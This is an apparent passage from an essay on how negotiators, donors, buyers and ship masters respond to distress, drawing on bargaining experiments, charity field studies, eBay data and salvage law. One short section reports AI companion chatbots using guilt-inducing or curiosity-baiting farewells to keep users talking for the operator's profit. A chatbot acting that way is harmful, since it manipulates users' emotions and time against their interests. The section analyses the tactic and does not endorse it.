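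The rate also depends heavily on the situation. Cherry, Frykblom and Shogren (2002) had dictators earn their money by answering quiz questions, then decide in complete anonymity how much to give. More than nine in ten gave nothing. They had little reason to give, because the recipient had no visible need, nobody was watching, and the dictators had a fairly good claim to the money. It isn't plausible that all of them lacked concern for other people. People may often maximise their own payoff because of the situation they are in, and companies can create that situation for their staff without hiring anyone unkind.

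It's hard to say whether laboratory experiments make people look more or less generous than they are. Dictators usually give away money that the experimenter handed them a few minutes earlier, and they know that researchers are studying what they do with it. Both of these should increase giving. But most dictators are students, and Engel found that students gave less than older adults.

The bigger problem is that the sums are small. When only $10 or $20 is at stake, people can look decent at little cost, and these experiments don't show how the same people would treat a debtor who owed them $50,000 and was about to lose her home.

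## Bargaining experiments: sadness, worry and disappointment at the table

Recipients in a dictator game must accept whatever they are given, but a negotiator can refuse, leaving both sides without a deal. A negotiator's distress therefore matters to a counterpart who cares whether she is unhappy, and also to anyone who wants the deal, because it suggests she may be about to walk out.

It is often hard to tell which of these the counterpart responded to. ESSEC Business School introduces its research on sadness with a story Nikita Khrushchev told *Life* magazine about the Cuban Missile Crisis. Robert Kennedy, almost in tears, told the Soviet ambassador that he hadn't seen his children for days and didn't know how much longer he and the President could "hold out against our generals". Khrushchev said this made him see that he had to change his position quickly. ESSEC gives Kennedy's sadness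 some of the credit, but alarm at what the generals might do could have moved Khrushchev even if he felt no pity for Kennedy.

### The phone sale

To study such displays under controlled conditions, van Kleef, de Dreu and Manstead (2006), in *Supplication and appeasement in conflict and negotiation*, had 84 Amsterdam students each sell a consignment of mobile phones. The students thought that the buyer was another student, but it was a computer program that made everyone the same six offers. The two sides had to agree on three terms, which were worth this much to the seller:

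| | Best for the seller | Worst for the seller | Points per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price of each phone | $150 (400 points) | $110 (0 points) | 50 |
| Warranty | 1 month (120 points) | 9 months (0 points) | 15 |
| Service contract | 1 month (240 points) | 9 months (0 points) | 30 |

The best possible deal was worth 760 points to the seller. The buyer's first offer was worth 110 and its last 285. Sellers didn't know what the terms were worth to the buyer. Sellers who earned more points got more tickets in a lottery for €50, but only those who reached a deal could enter, so they had reasons both to hold out and to settle.

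After the first, third and fifth rounds, the seller read a typed message announcing the buyer's next offer. One group read only the offer. In the other four groups, the buyer also expressed disappointment, worry, guilt or regret, for example by writing "This worries me quite a lot". Disappointment and worry are supplication emotions, meaning they convey a need for support.

Before the first message, all five groups were asking for about the same amount, 677 points on average. By the sixth round, their demands differed. These figures exclude eight students who reached a deal earlier.

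| Buyer's emotion | Seller's demand in round six | Difference from no emotion |
|---|---|---|
| Worry | 422 | −70 |
| Disappointment | 435 | −57 |
| None | 492 | |
| Regret | 527 | +35 |
| Guilt | 573 | +81 |

Each $5 step in the price was worth 50 points, so a buyer who expressed disappointment or worry in three short messages won the equivalent of an extra $6 or $7 off each phone.

Sellers conceded least to the guilty buyer. In a follow-up experiment with another 84 students, those who faced a guilty buyer expected it to make bigger concessions later, which is probably why they conceded so little. They were using the buyer's feelings to predict what it would do next, and a seller with no concern for the buyer could have done the same.

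The exact sizes of these effects aren't reliable, because each group had only about 15 sellers and baselines varied a lot between experiments. In the follow-up, sellers who faced an unemotional buyer finished at 430 points, slightly lower than those who had faced a disappointed buyer in the first experiment.

Showing disappointment or worry also gave sellers a worse impression of the buyer. On a seven-point scale, they rated the disappointed buyer 3.2 and the worried one 3.8, compared with 4.0 for the unemotional buyer and 4.5 for the guilty one. They tended to see the disappointed and worried buyers as self-absorbed.

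### Sellers who didn't trust the buyer

In their second experiment, van Kleef and colleagues first measured how trusting 154 students were by asking how far they agreed with statements such as "Most people are basically honest". Over the six rounds, the more trusting half asked a disappointed buyer for 510 points on average and a guilty one for 586. The buyer's emotion made almost no difference to the less trusting half, who asked for 531 and 537. They were also more likely to report ignoring the buyer's stated feelings. This experiment had no unemotional buyer, so we can't tell how much of the 76-point gap among trusting sellers was due to disappointment and how much to guilt.

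The third experiment, with 94 students, included an unemotional buyer and changed the level of trust directly. Sellers saw what they thought were the buyer's answers to a personality test, which made the buyer look either cooperative or competitive. When the buyer looked cooperative, sellers finished at 393 points if it was disappointed, 472 if it was unemotional and 553 if it was guilty. When the buyer looked competitive, they finished between 439 and 449 whatever it claimed to feel.

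The distrustful sellers treated the buyer's disappointment as cheap talk. The trusting sellers took it at face value, and it cost them points.

Belief may not have been the only thing that changed in the third experiment. The test included items about giving up a bus seat for older people and valuing love over money. A buyer who seems to do well on it is easier to believe but also easier to like, and sellers may have wanted to help. Repeating the experiment with a likeable buyer known to exaggerate would show whether belief or liking mattered more.

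### Sadness face to face

*Weep and get more* (Sinaceur, Kopelman and colleagues, 2015) reports three experiments in which people negotiated in person. According to ScienceAlert, 232 student volunteers took part. They had 25 minutes to prepare and 25 minutes to negotiate, while acting out an emotion the researchers had assigned them. The people across the table had to respond to the acted sadness as if it might be real.

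Sad negotiators won larger concessions only when the other person had some reason for concern. In the first experiment, people conceded more to a sad negotiator if they saw the negotiator as having little power or expected to deal with them again. In the second, people conceded more if they thought of the relationship as collaborative, and in the third, if they thought it inappropriate to blame others. In all three, the recipients' greater concern for the sad person statistically accounted for the extra concessions.

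Fear of losing the deal explains the low-power result least well. A negotiator with little power usually has no better alternative, so her sadness isn't much of a sign that she will walk away. If her counterparts had cared only about their own results, they would have had no reason to give her more, and might well have demanded more from her.

Future dealings are more ambiguous. According to ESSEC, recipients who expected to meet again thought a good working relationship was important, but they could have wanted one for purely practical reasons. The second experiment helps clarify this, because sadness was effective in a collaborative relationship even when people didn't expect to meet again. It wasn't effective when they saw the relationship as a simple exchange.

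The third experiment also compared sadness with anger, and sadness could win larger concessions. People who express anger are blaming someone, which is out of place where blame is thought inappropriate. Sadness may have a similar advantage when people bargain over something they hold sacred, such as a burial ground. An angry demand could easily make the other side more determined to refuse, whereas sadness draws attention to need and evokes sympathy.

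These experiments fit the view that a display works by appealing to a stake the counterpart already has. But the evidence that concern led to the concessions comes from the counterparts' own accounts, and people who have just given something away may prefer to think they did it out of concern.

### Selfish negotiators who gave way

The result hardest to reconcile with that view comes from another phone-sale experiment. Before the sale, van Kleef and van Lange measured how much 115 students cared about other people's results (*What other's disappointment may do to selfish people*, 2008). Each student made nine choices about dividing points with a stranger. In one, the options were 480 points each, 540 for the student and 280 for the stranger, or 480 for the student and 80 for the stranger.

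Students who usually chose the equal split counted as prosocial. Those who usually took the most points for themselves were individualists, and those who preferred to be as far ahead as possible, even if that meant fewer points for themselves, were competitors. Van Kleef and van Lange grouped the last two as "proselfs", for a total of 59 prosocials and 51 proselfs. They dropped five students whose choices followed no consistent pattern.

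They had two competing hypotheses about disappointment. If people concede to a disappointed opponent out of concern, prosocials should respond more strongly. If people concede because disappointment threatens their own results, proselfs should respond more strongly, since they pay closer attention to anything that might cost them a deal. These were the average demands over the six rounds:

| Buyer's emotion | Proself sellers | Prosocial sellers |
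|---|---|---|
| Disappointment | 469 | 546 |
| None | 564 | 534 |
| Anger | 551 | 512 |

Proselfs asked a disappointed buyer for 95 points less than an unemotional one, while the differences among prosocials were too small to be significant. The result held when van Kleef and van Lange looked only at the 42 individualists. Because only about 17 proselfs faced each kind of buyer, the true effect could be from about 35 to 155 points, but it is unlikely to be zero.

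Van Kleef and van Lange favour the second hypothesis. Sellers who failed to reach a deal couldn't enter the lottery, so a selfish seller had good reason to keep a disappointed buyer from giving up. Cutting a demand from 564 points to 469 is worthwhile if it makes a deal more than about 1.2 times as likely, for example by raising the chance from 60 to 75 percent. On this reading, the selfish sellers had a practical interest in the buyer's state of mind, and anyone trying only to maximise their own payoff would have conceded too.

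Other research supports this view of selfish people. Van Kleef and van Lange cite an experiment in which proselfs cooperated considerably more when they expected to meet the other person again, while prosocials cooperated equally either way. They also point out that companies often try hard to soothe a disappointed customer because they want to keep the business.

But it is odd that anger didn't work as well, since an angry buyer seems at least as likely to walk out as a disappointed one. In a review of earlier research, *Emotions in negotiations* (Lelieveld, 2013) explains that people often concede more to an angry negotiator because they think he won't give in. In an experiment by Sinaceur and Tiedens, they did so only when they had poor alternatives to a deal, as one would expect if they were afraid of losing it.

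The wording of the messages may explain some of this. After the third round, the disappointed buyer wrote "This is going wrong", while the angry one complained only that the negotiation was getting on its nerves. Selfish sellers may have reacted to the warning that the talks were failing. But the phrase can't have been enough by itself, because the guilty buyer in the 2006 experiment used nearly the same words and sellers asked it for more. Perhaps they expected a guilty buyer to put things right itself.

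Van Kleef and van Lange also tried to identify the motive by asking sellers afterwards how much they had wanted to satisfy the buyer. They used a mediation analysis, which tests whether one factor can account for the relationship between two others. When they controlled for the sellers' answers, proselfs and prosocials no longer differed significantly in how they had responded to disappointment. They concluded that disappointment had made proself sellers want to satisfy the buyer.

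However, the gap between proselfs and prosocials was due more to prosocials losing interest in pleasing a disappointed buyer than to proselfs gaining it. On a seven-point scale, prosocials' wish to satisfy the buyer fell from 3.3 when the buyer was unemotional to 2.5 when it was disappointed, while proselfs' wish rose only from 2.9 to 3.2. Sellers could also give the same answer whether they felt sorry for the buyer or only wanted to save the deal, and nobody asked them how likely they thought the talks were to fail.

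A proself can still have some concern for the other person. Suppose a student values each of the stranger's points at 0.2 of her own. She would value 540 points for herself and 280 for the stranger at 596, and an equal split of 480 each at only 576, so she would choose the first option, as an individualist does. Anyone whose weight on the stranger's points is between about −0.3 and 0.3 would make the same choice. Some of the selfish sellers may therefore have cared a little about the buyer, although this doesn't explain why they responded more than people who cared a lot.

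Guilt might explain why selfish sellers conceded to a disappointed buyer. Van Kleef and van Lange describe an experiment by Ketelaar and Au in which proselfs became more cooperative when the researchers made them feel guilty, and did so more than prosocials. If the buyer's disappointment made selfish sellers feel guilty, they may have conceded to relieve that feeling rather than to save the deal.

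It's harder to say why prosocials didn't respond. They may not have thought a buyer who wanted cheaper phones was in need. A person can care about others and still see no reason to pay them for being disappointed, particularly when haggling over money. Van Kleef and Van Lange expect disappointment to affect prosocials more when the setting is more cooperative.

### An experiment that could settle it

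Another version of the phone sale could separate fear of losing the deal from concern and guilt. It would vary whether the buyer can refuse and what it is upset about. If the seller knew that the buyer had to accept her final demand, she would not need to fear that a disappointed buyer would refuse. If the buyer was upset about a failed exam, the seller might feel sorry for it but would have no reason to feel guilty. The table shows when each motive should make selfish sellers concede more to an upset buyer than to an unemotional one under the same rules.

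| | Fear of losing the deal | Concern | Guilt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disappointed with the offers, and can refuse | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Disappointed with the offers, but must accept | No | Yes | Yes |
| Calmly warns that it may refuse | Yes | No | No |
| Upset about a failed exam, and can refuse | No | Yes | No |

The researchers could also tell some sellers that another buyer was waiting with an offer almost as good. Sellers who were only afraid of losing the deal should then stop caring whether the first buyer was disappointed. The same conditions could be used with a language model as the seller.

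Until somebody runs such an experiment, fear of losing the deal looks like the likeliest motive.

### Guilt or weakness

Disappointment can also suggest that a negotiator will accept a bad deal. Van Kleef and van Lange mention an experiment by Thompson, Valley and Kramer in which negotiators felt more successful when the other side was disappointed than when it was happy, regardless of how well they had actually done. Negotiators who think they are winning may see no need to concede.

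Gert-Jan Lelieveld and his colleagues used the ultimatum game to study when expressing disappointment helps a negotiator in *Does communicating disappointment in negotiations help or hurt?* (2013). In this game, one player proposes how to split something and the other accepts or rejects the split. If the second player rejects it, both get nothing. Fradera describes the first experiment in *When do negative emotions give you an edge in negotiations?* (2013). Students filled in a questionnaire about how they negotiate, then read a message from a fictitious counterpart who was angry or disappointed about their answers.

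Students made similar offers to angry and disappointed counterparts from their own university. But when the counterpart came from a rival university, they offered less to a disappointed one than to an angry one. The same happened in a second experiment when students negotiated for a group instead of themselves. In both experiments, students who felt guiltier made more generous offers to a disappointed counterpart, but guilt didn't predict what they offered an angry one.

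Lelieveld and his colleagues take disappointment to be a sign of weakness, which people reward if it makes them feel guilty and exploit if it doesn't. Students who felt little guilt seem to have thought that a disappointed counterpart wouldn't reject a bad offer, even though the counterpart could. The selfish phone sellers must have thought the opposite if they were trying to save the deal. The difference may be that the phone buyer complained repeatedly about the terms during the talks, while the disappointed student had not yet seen an offer.

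Lelieveld also reports brain-imaging results in which anger made people more concerned for themselves than disappointment did. This is some evidence against the idea that disappointment works by making people fear for their own outcomes, though it might still work that way on the most selfish people.

The target of the disappointment also matters. In *Disappointed in you, angry about your offer* (2011), disappointment helped when it was about the person and anger helped when it was about the offer. This makes sense if disappointment works through guilt, because people feel worse when they have let somebody down than when they hear that their price is too high. The phone buyer was disappointed "about this", so guilt is a somewhat less likely explanation for why selfish sellers gave way.

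In the experiment on delegated selfishness, agents gave recipients very little, but the recipients had no chance to plead. In the experiment with group representatives, counterparts did show disappointment, and the representatives offered them less than they offered angry counterparts. A property manager may likewise feel that being hard on a disappointed tenant is part of his duty to the landlord, so the tenant might do better to write to the landlord directly.

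### What a display costs later

A negotiator who wins a concession by showing distress may lose some goodwill. Sharma, Elfenbein and colleagues, in *The Effects of Emotional Expressions in Negotiation*, combined 64 published and unpublished studies from three decades. Negotiators who expressed negative emotions generally won more concessions, but the other side trusted them less. This average mixes anger with distress, so we can't use it to estimate how much trust a sad or worried negotiator loses. It can also hide large differences between emotions. Guilt is also a negative emotion, but phone sellers asked for more when the other side expressed it.

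The loss may be greater if the emotion turns out to be false. Researchers have studied this mainly with anger and happiness. People seem to mind more when an opponent fakes anger than when he hides it behind a friendly manner, probably because faking it is an attempt to get something out of them. Faked distress has the same purpose, so they may well resent it too.

The risk of being found out deters people from faking distress only if they could lose enough by it. Suppose a supplier could win 10 by pretending to be worried about its finances, with a 20 percent chance that the customer finds out. If the customer would then take away business worth 60 to the supplier, the expected loss is 12, which is more than the supplier would gain. But a supplier that never expects to deal with this customer again has no future business to lose.

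Expected future dealings were also one of the conditions that made sadness effective in the experiments by Sinaceur and colleagues. So faked distress may work best on the people who are most dangerous to deceive, which gives those people some reason to believe the distress they see. A stranger who will never see the signaller again has less reason to believe her or to care.

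## Field experiments and market records

A student in a laboratory usually has to read the other person's message before deciding what to do. Outside the laboratory, people can often avoid hearing or reading the appeal. A shopper can use another door, a householder can ignore the bell, and a buyer on eBay can look at another seller's listing. The display of distress may also come from a professional fundraiser, or from a firm that profits when the display works.

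### Bell-ringers at a supermarket

Before Christmas, volunteers for the Salvation Army, a large charity, collect donations outside American shops by ringing a bell beside a red kettle. Andreoni, Rao and Trachtman (2017), in *Avoiding the Ask*, used this campaign to vary how easily people could ignore a request. On four weekdays in December 2009, they placed bell-ringers at a supermarket near Boston, sometimes at one of its two main doors and sometimes at both. Half the time, the bell-ringers kept quiet and avoided eye contact. The rest of the time, they tried to catch each shopper's eye and said, "Hi, how are you? Merry Christmas. Please give today."

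These are the results, adjusted for the day and the time of day:

| | Givers per 23 minutes | Donations per 92 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Silent, one door | 7.4 | $30 |
| Silent, both doors | 12.4 | $63 |
| Asking, one door | 11.5 | $51 |
| Asking, both doors | 19.0 | $91 |

Asking raised the number of givers by more than half, whether one door or both had a bell-ringer. Yet anyone who heard the bell and saw the red apron already knew that the charity wanted money, and the words "please give today" added no information about who needed it or how badly. An altruist who responds only to how bad things are would have given the same amount without being asked. The extra money must have come from a reaction to being asked, such as empathy, guilt or the wish to look decent.

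Asking also drove people away, though hardly anyone avoided the bell-ringers who stayed silent. When a bell-ringer asked at one door only, traffic through that door was about a third lower than when she stood there in silence. When bell-ringers asked at both doors, it was about a quarter lower.

Most of the missing shoppers seem to have used a third door, around the corner, which led through a recycling area. The researchers hadn't realised people could enter there, so they didn't count at that door and had to infer the avoidance from the drop in traffic at the main doors. To check this, they returned in the summer of 2013 and counted at all three doors for four days with no bell-ringers. Traffic through the main doors barely differed between the time slots they had used for the different conditions. In the original experiment, 15 of the 32 asking sessions had less traffic than any of the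 32 silent ones.

Some avoidance is therefore hard to doubt, but its size is less certain. The experiment had only 16 blocks of time. The researchers had no data from that week without bell-ringers, so they used the blocks with a silent bell-ringer at one door as the baseline. Trachtman rang the bell at the first door herself throughout, and both bell-ringers were 22-year-old women, so shoppers might have reacted differently to somebody else.

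Andreoni and colleagues conclude that most of the shoppers who changed doors wouldn't have given anyway and went out of their way to avoid saying no. When a bell-ringer asked at only one door, that door had 11.5 givers per session, compared with 9.9 at the same door when both doors had someone asking and avoidance was harder. If the avoiders had mostly been sympathetic shoppers trying not to spend money, the number of givers should have fallen along with traffic.

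This fits only part of their explanation. They think people know that a request will stir their empathy, and avoid it to control both their giving and their guilt, as a dieter avoids chocolate cake. But if few of the avoiders would have given, they were mostly avoiding the guilt, or perhaps just the awkwardness.

The discomfort was probably small. Reaching the third door from the first took about 70 feet of extra walking, which the researchers value at 8 cents of a shopper's time. When Trachtman and others repeated the experiment at a supermarket in Anchorage, Alaska, raising money for a little-known kidney charity, fewer people avoided the request, and they did so mainly when the temperature was just above freezing. At 0°F (−18°C), nobody seemed to avoid it.

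### A day's warning

In *Testing for Altruism and Social Pressure in Charitable Giving*, DellaVigna, List and Malmendier (2012) gave some people longer to prepare. In 2008, their fundraisers visited 7,668 homes in wealthy towns around Chicago, collecting either for a local children's hospital or for a hurricane research centre in another state. Some households had no warning. Others found a flyer on their doorknob the day before, giving the hour of the visit. Some flyers also had a box that residents could tick if they didn't want to be disturbed.

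A purely altruistic giver should use the flyer to make sure she is home for the visit, or send a cheque if she can't be, whereas someone who gives because she dislikes refusing people face to face should use it to avoid the visit.

Without a warning, 41 percent of households opened the door. The plain flyer reduced that share by about a tenth, and the flyer with a box reduced it by about a quarter. The plain flyer did not change the share of households that gave, but the box cut it by about two percentage points, from a starting level of between 5 and 7 percent. That drop was entirely in gifts of $10 or less. Only one household gave by post or online.

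There is strong evidence that people avoided the door, but weaker evidence that the box reduced giving, because only 1,070 households got a box. The true fall in giving could be anywhere from 0.3 to 3.6 percentage points, and the result for the hospital alone isn't statistically significant.

To separate altruism from pressure, DellaVigna and colleagues fitted a mathematical model to these results and those of another experiment, in which visitors offered people up to $10 to answer a survey. The researchers measured how much more often people came to the door when they expected to be paid, and used this to put a dollar value on avoiding a fundraiser.

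| | Children's hospital | Hurricane centre |
|---|---|---|
| Discomfort of giving nothing in person | $3.75 | $1.44 |
| Donors who would give something without any pressure | 75% | 85% |
| Share of the money that would still come in | 73% | 82% |
| Donors who were glad of the visit | 52% | 53% |
| Average effect of a visit on the household | −$1.10 | −$0.44 |
| Money raised per household, after the fundraiser's wages | $0.24 | −$0.14 |

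Most donors would thus have given something without any pressure, but only about half were glad the fundraiser came. The difference comes from people who would happily have given $2 but gave $5 under pressure, and wished they had been out.

The model's estimates also imply that pressure works only on people who already put some value on the gift. The model assumes that the discomfort falls steadily as the gift gets bigger and disappears at $10, so each dollar given to the hospital relieves 37.5 cents of it. A householder who cared nothing about the hospital would put up with the discomfort and keep her money. One who valued giving her first dollar at 70 cents would keep it if left alone but give it on the doorstep, because 70 cents plus 37.5 cents is more than a dollar.

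That result depends on how much the discomfort falls as the gift grows. If even a token gift removed all of it, someone with no concern for the hospital would give a dollar to escape $3.75 worth of discomfort.

The discomfort also depends on the cause. The estimate for the hospital is more than twice as high as the one for the hurricane researchers, and the two should have been the same if people only felt awkward about turning away a student on the doorstep. Perhaps most people think it is worse to refuse sick children. Someone who wouldn't give just to meet a need may therefore still give when the need is believable, because she would feel worse about refusing.

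In September and October 2008, at the height of the financial crisis, people gave much less. The researchers suggest that refusing had become easier because householders could say that times were hard. If so, some householders were responding to a distress signal with one of their own. However, the researchers had too few visits in those months to be sure of their explanation.

### What avoidance says about the route

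A self-interested maximiser has no reason to walk 70 feet to avoid a request, or to pay $1 to leave a dictator game. He might still tick the opt-out box on a flyer, to save himself answering the door to someone he is going to refuse. About one household in nine ticked it, and some of these people may have been busy rather than soft-hearted. But a maximiser would have given nothing anyway, so maximisers ticking the box can't explain why it reduced giving.

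Dislike of interruptions could explain the missing donors if they were altruists who found callers tiresome. But DellaVigna and colleagues argue that such people would have posted a cheque, and almost nobody did. Interruption is an even less likely explanation at the supermarket, because saying no takes a second or two, while walking to the third door took about sixteen seconds.

Concern for reputation is a poor explanation for ticking the box. The fundraiser, and perhaps the neighbours, can see from a ticked box on the front door that the household is avoiding her, so someone who wanted to look generous would do better to be out when she calls. Empathy and guilt at breaking a norm are more plausible motives, but avoidance alone can't show which is responsible, because a person who expects to feel either one has a reason to stay away.

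Andreoni and colleagues favour empathy as the explanation, while DellaVigna and colleagues favour social pressure, which in their model is an unpleasant feeling that only the fundraiser's presence causes. Andreoni's group concede that the pressure model could explain their results too. The distinction matters to someone who can plead only by letter, because a moving letter can arouse empathy but can't exert that pressure. The lack of posted cheques suggests that much of the giving required a person at the door, though the flyers only announced a visit and made little attempt to move anyone.

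Signallers may not lose much when people avoid them. By the model's estimates, the flyer with an opt-out box raised the hospital's takings after fundraisers' wages from 24 to 29 cents per household, because fundraisers could skip the homes that had ticked it. Households were better off too. Signallers lose more when an organisation arranges the avoidance for everyone, for example with an online form, because they also lose the staff who would have been glad to help.

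### Eager sellers on eBay

A buyer haggling over a stranger's stamps has little reason to care about the stranger's welfare. *On the Empirical Content of Cheap-Talk Signaling* (Backus, Blake and Tadelis, 2019) examined what happens in such a market when sellers show buyers that they are keen to sell.

Some eBay listings have an asking price but allow buyers to offer less. When the asking price was a multiple of $100 instead of a nearby figure such as $198, offers were 8 to 12 percent lower, but the item was 15 to 25 percent more likely to sell. *Cheap Talk, Round Numbers, and the Economics of Negotiation* (2015), an earlier version of the study, reported smaller estimates of both effects and also that offers arrived 6 to 11 days sooner.

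A round price such as $200 is cheap talk, because the seller could just as easily have typed $198. Buyers were still right to take it as a sign of weakness. In a 2016 draft based on 10.5 million listings of coins, toys and other collectibles, Backus and colleagues found that sellers with round prices were more likely to accept a given offer and made less aggressive counter-offers when they refused.

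The round number itself had an effect, even if items with round prices were also worse. The researchers showed this by comparing British and American buyers who saw the same British listings on eBay. The site converts prices into dollars in American searches, so a price of £100 looks round to a buyer in London but not to one in Boston.

eBay buyers offered less to a seller who seemed eager, as the theory of revealed weakness predicts. A sympathetic buyer would have offered more, but the listing gives no reason for sympathy, because the seller might need the rent or might only be tired of haggling, and the researchers don't try to tell these apart. The records therefore show how buyers respond to eagerness when they have no reason to pity the seller. They don't show how buyers would respond if she said she was about to lose her home.

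A seller who asks a round price gets lower offers but a quicker sale. Suppose an odd asking price gives her a 20 percent chance of selling at $150, and a round one a 24 percent chance of selling at $135. If the item is worth $40 to her unsold, she gains $22.00 on average with the odd price and $22.80 with the round one. If it is worth $100, she gains $10.00 with the odd price and $8.40 with the round one. In this example, the round price is better for anyone who values the item at less than $60. Sellers in no hurry would lose by asking a round price, which keeps the signal honest even though it is free.

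Some of the extra sales occur because eager sellers accept offers more readily. But round prices also attracted more offers, as well as lower ones, so buyers did respond. They probably expected a bargain and chose these listings over others. A debtor who tells her bank that she is desperate to settle doesn't attract other banks, so she may get worse terms without getting a faster deal.

The pattern also appears outside collectibles, and among buyers as well as sellers. In Illinois property records, homes listed at round prices sold for less than those listed at nearby precise prices. On eBay, buyers who opened with a round offer got tougher responses.

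### Chatbots that ask users to stay

The operators of AI companion apps have a commercial reason to keep people talking. The emotional farewells that De Freitas and colleagues studied are also hard to anticipate. A shopper can see a bell-ringer from the car park, but the chatbot appeals to the user only after the user has invited a reply by saying goodbye.

The concession here is the user's time, which people gave mostly out of curiosity or anger. Curiosity is a form of practical interest. If the chatbot hints at something the user will miss, staying might benefit him, so the hint could work even if he feels nothing for the chatbot. An angry user who stays to tell the chatbot that it has no right to stop him doesn't see himself as conceding anything, but the operator still gets the extra minutes.

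These extra minutes are profitable only if few enough users leave for good. Suppose a user would bring the operator another $100 over the coming year, and a guilt-inducing farewell keeps him on the app long enough to earn the operator an extra 50 cents. The tactic loses money if it drives away more than one user in 200. The experiments asked people whether they would stop using the app, but people may not do what they say they will, so we can't tell from their answers whether the tactic is profitable.

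### Motives behind the numbers

An operator that looked only at how long people stayed would count both the angry user and any users who felt sorry for the chatbot as successes. Other records of behaviour also don't show why people acted as they did. Most shoppers at the supermarket neither gave nor changed doors. A maximiser would do the same, but so would someone who had given on the way in or who preferred another charity.

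DellaVigna and colleagues asked 144 people how much they had given over the past year. Respondents reported giving an average of $26 at the door, $66 by phone, $115 by post and $295 through other channels such as friends and employers, counting no more than $1,000 per person for each type of request. Someone who turned a fundraiser away may therefore have given generously elsewhere. The model's estimate that about three quarters of households had no altruism applies only to the two charities in the experiment.

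Field experiments are best at showing what happens when one thing changes, such as a spoken request, a box on a flyer or the way a price looks. Putting a value on a motive requires further assumptions. DellaVigna and colleagues' estimate of the discomfort of refusing the hospital ranged from $2.42 to $5.00, depending on how they assumed altruism varies between households. Some conclusions depended less on that assumption. The share of the hospital's donors who were glad of the visit stayed between 51 and 54 percent, and a model without any social pressure fitted the data far worse.

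One version of the model included people with neither altruism nor discomfort about refusing, who would behave towards fundraisers as maximisers do. Their estimated share was 14 percent of households, with a margin of error from zero to about 40 percent.

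## Legal duties to respond to distress, and what rescue records show

A householder who cares nothing for a charity and doesn't mind refusing can close the door on its fundraiser and lose nothing. If the law fined him for closing it, he would have a reason to listen, provided the expected fine was worse for him than listening. How strong that reason is in practice depends on who finds out about a refusal and what they do about it.

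### The duty at sea

When a boat is sinking, a passing cargo ship may be the only help available. Article 98 of the United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea (UNCLOS) therefore obliges every state to make rules for the masters of ships that fly its flag. According to the Cranston Inquiry's *Legal Framework* (2025), prepared for a British investigation into deaths in the English Channel, a master must "render assistance to any person found at sea in danger of being lost", as far as he can without serious danger to his ship, crew or passengers. If he hears that people in distress need help, he must go to them with all possible speed, so far as this can reasonably be expected of him.

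Regulation 33 in Chapter V of the Safety of Life at Sea Convention (SOLAS) requires a ship's master who is in a position to help to go "with all speed" once he has information from any source that people are in distress. He may stay away only if he is unable to help or if he considers going unreasonable or unnecessary in the special circumstances of the case, and he must then record his reason in the ship's log. Lloyd's List, a shipping newspaper, reports that purely commercial reasons probably wouldn't justify staying away.

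The regulation used to require a ship's master to respond to distress on receiving "a signal". The *Amendments to the International Convention for the Safety of Life at Sea* replaced "a signal" with "information", so a master who learns from an aircraft that a boat is drifting now has a duty to the people on board even if none of them has called for help.

Neither treaty specifies a penalty for a master who sails on, as Lloyd's List points out, so each state must set its own. American law allows a fine of up to $1,000, two years in prison or both. If a detour costs $40,000 in fuel and time, a maximiser would not make it just to avoid the fine. The threat of prison might be enough, but the master risks prison, while the shipowner usually pays for the detour. Article 11 of the 1910 Brussels Convention obliged masters to help everybody, "even though an enemy", but exempted the owner from liability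 if the master failed to. The 1989 Salvage Convention has a similar exemption.

An owner who cared only about money would therefore prefer a master who didn't notice distant boats. SOLAS forbids owners to stop a master from doing what he thinks necessary for safety of life at sea, but a master who expects trouble at work over every late arrival doesn't need an order to ignore a distant boat.

### Paying rescuers and limiting the price

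Maritime law also gives rescuers a practical interest in helping. Salvage is a reward for saving a ship or cargo from danger, and the owner of the saved property owes it even without a contract. Lennox-King explains in *Laying the Mark to Port and Starboard* that the rescuer must be a volunteer, meaning someone with no earlier obligation to do the work, and that the work must produce a useful result. Rescuers who save lives as the law requires can still earn this reward. South Africa's *Wreck and Salvage Act* (1996), for example, states that a ship's master who obeys the duty to help people keeps any right to salvage.

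The prospect of a reward brings tugs to ships in trouble, but it doesn't stop tug masters from charging whatever a desperate captain will pay. In *The Port Caledonia and The Anna*, an English case from 1903, one sailing ship was dragging her anchors and drifting dangerously close to another. A tug arrived, and its master demanded "£1,000 or no rope". The captain agreed, since losing the ships would have cost far more. The court set the bargain aside and awarded the tug £200.

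The tug master had behaved like the seller who charges a desperate buyer 100 instead of 60, and the court took away most of what he gained by it. The US Supreme Court had ruled similarly in *Post v. Jones* (1856), a dispute over the sale of cargo from a wrecked whaling ship to the crews that found her. A captain can sometimes sell his ship and cargo out of necessity, but the court refused to apply that rule where the buyer could have saved the crew and cargo and instead drove a bargain that the captain had to accept as "the price of safety".

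Courts enforce some deals that captains make in trouble. In *Connolly v. The Steamship Dracona*, decided in Quebec in 1896, the Exchequer Court treated a salvage agreement as valid unless the tug's master had exploited the ship's distress to make an extortionate demand.

Lawyers disagree about why courts interfere with salvage agreements. Lennox-King says salvage law considers both how the parties reached their agreement and whether its terms are fair, and would like it to give more weight to the first. Kennefick (2025), in *The just price in salvage contracts*, argues that only an unjust price matters, and that courts can also raise a price that is unfairly low. On that view, a captain who negotiated calmly but agreed to pay five times too much should get relief. The power to raise a price counts against the idea that courts only want to protect people in distress, because it also protects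 rescuers.

Most salvors now avoid the problem by using a standard contract called Lloyd's Open Form. They work on the basis of "no cure, no pay", and arbitrators set the reward afterwards, so nobody has to haggle while the ship is in danger. Kennefick thinks the rule against unjust prices was one of the main causes of such contracts, and that their success explains why the leading cases are so old.

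Shipowners may still argue about whether to sign a contract after one ship has answered another's call for help. The Federal Court of Australia's *Salvage Learnings from the Thor Commander* describes a loaded cargo ship in trouble, at one point 16 nautical miles from the nearest reef. A much larger ship, the *Xinfa Hai*, answered her urgency call and was standing by within hours. The two owners then had "something of a stand-off" over agreeing to the standard contract. The *Xinfa Hai*'s owner wanted to settle the terms before going further.

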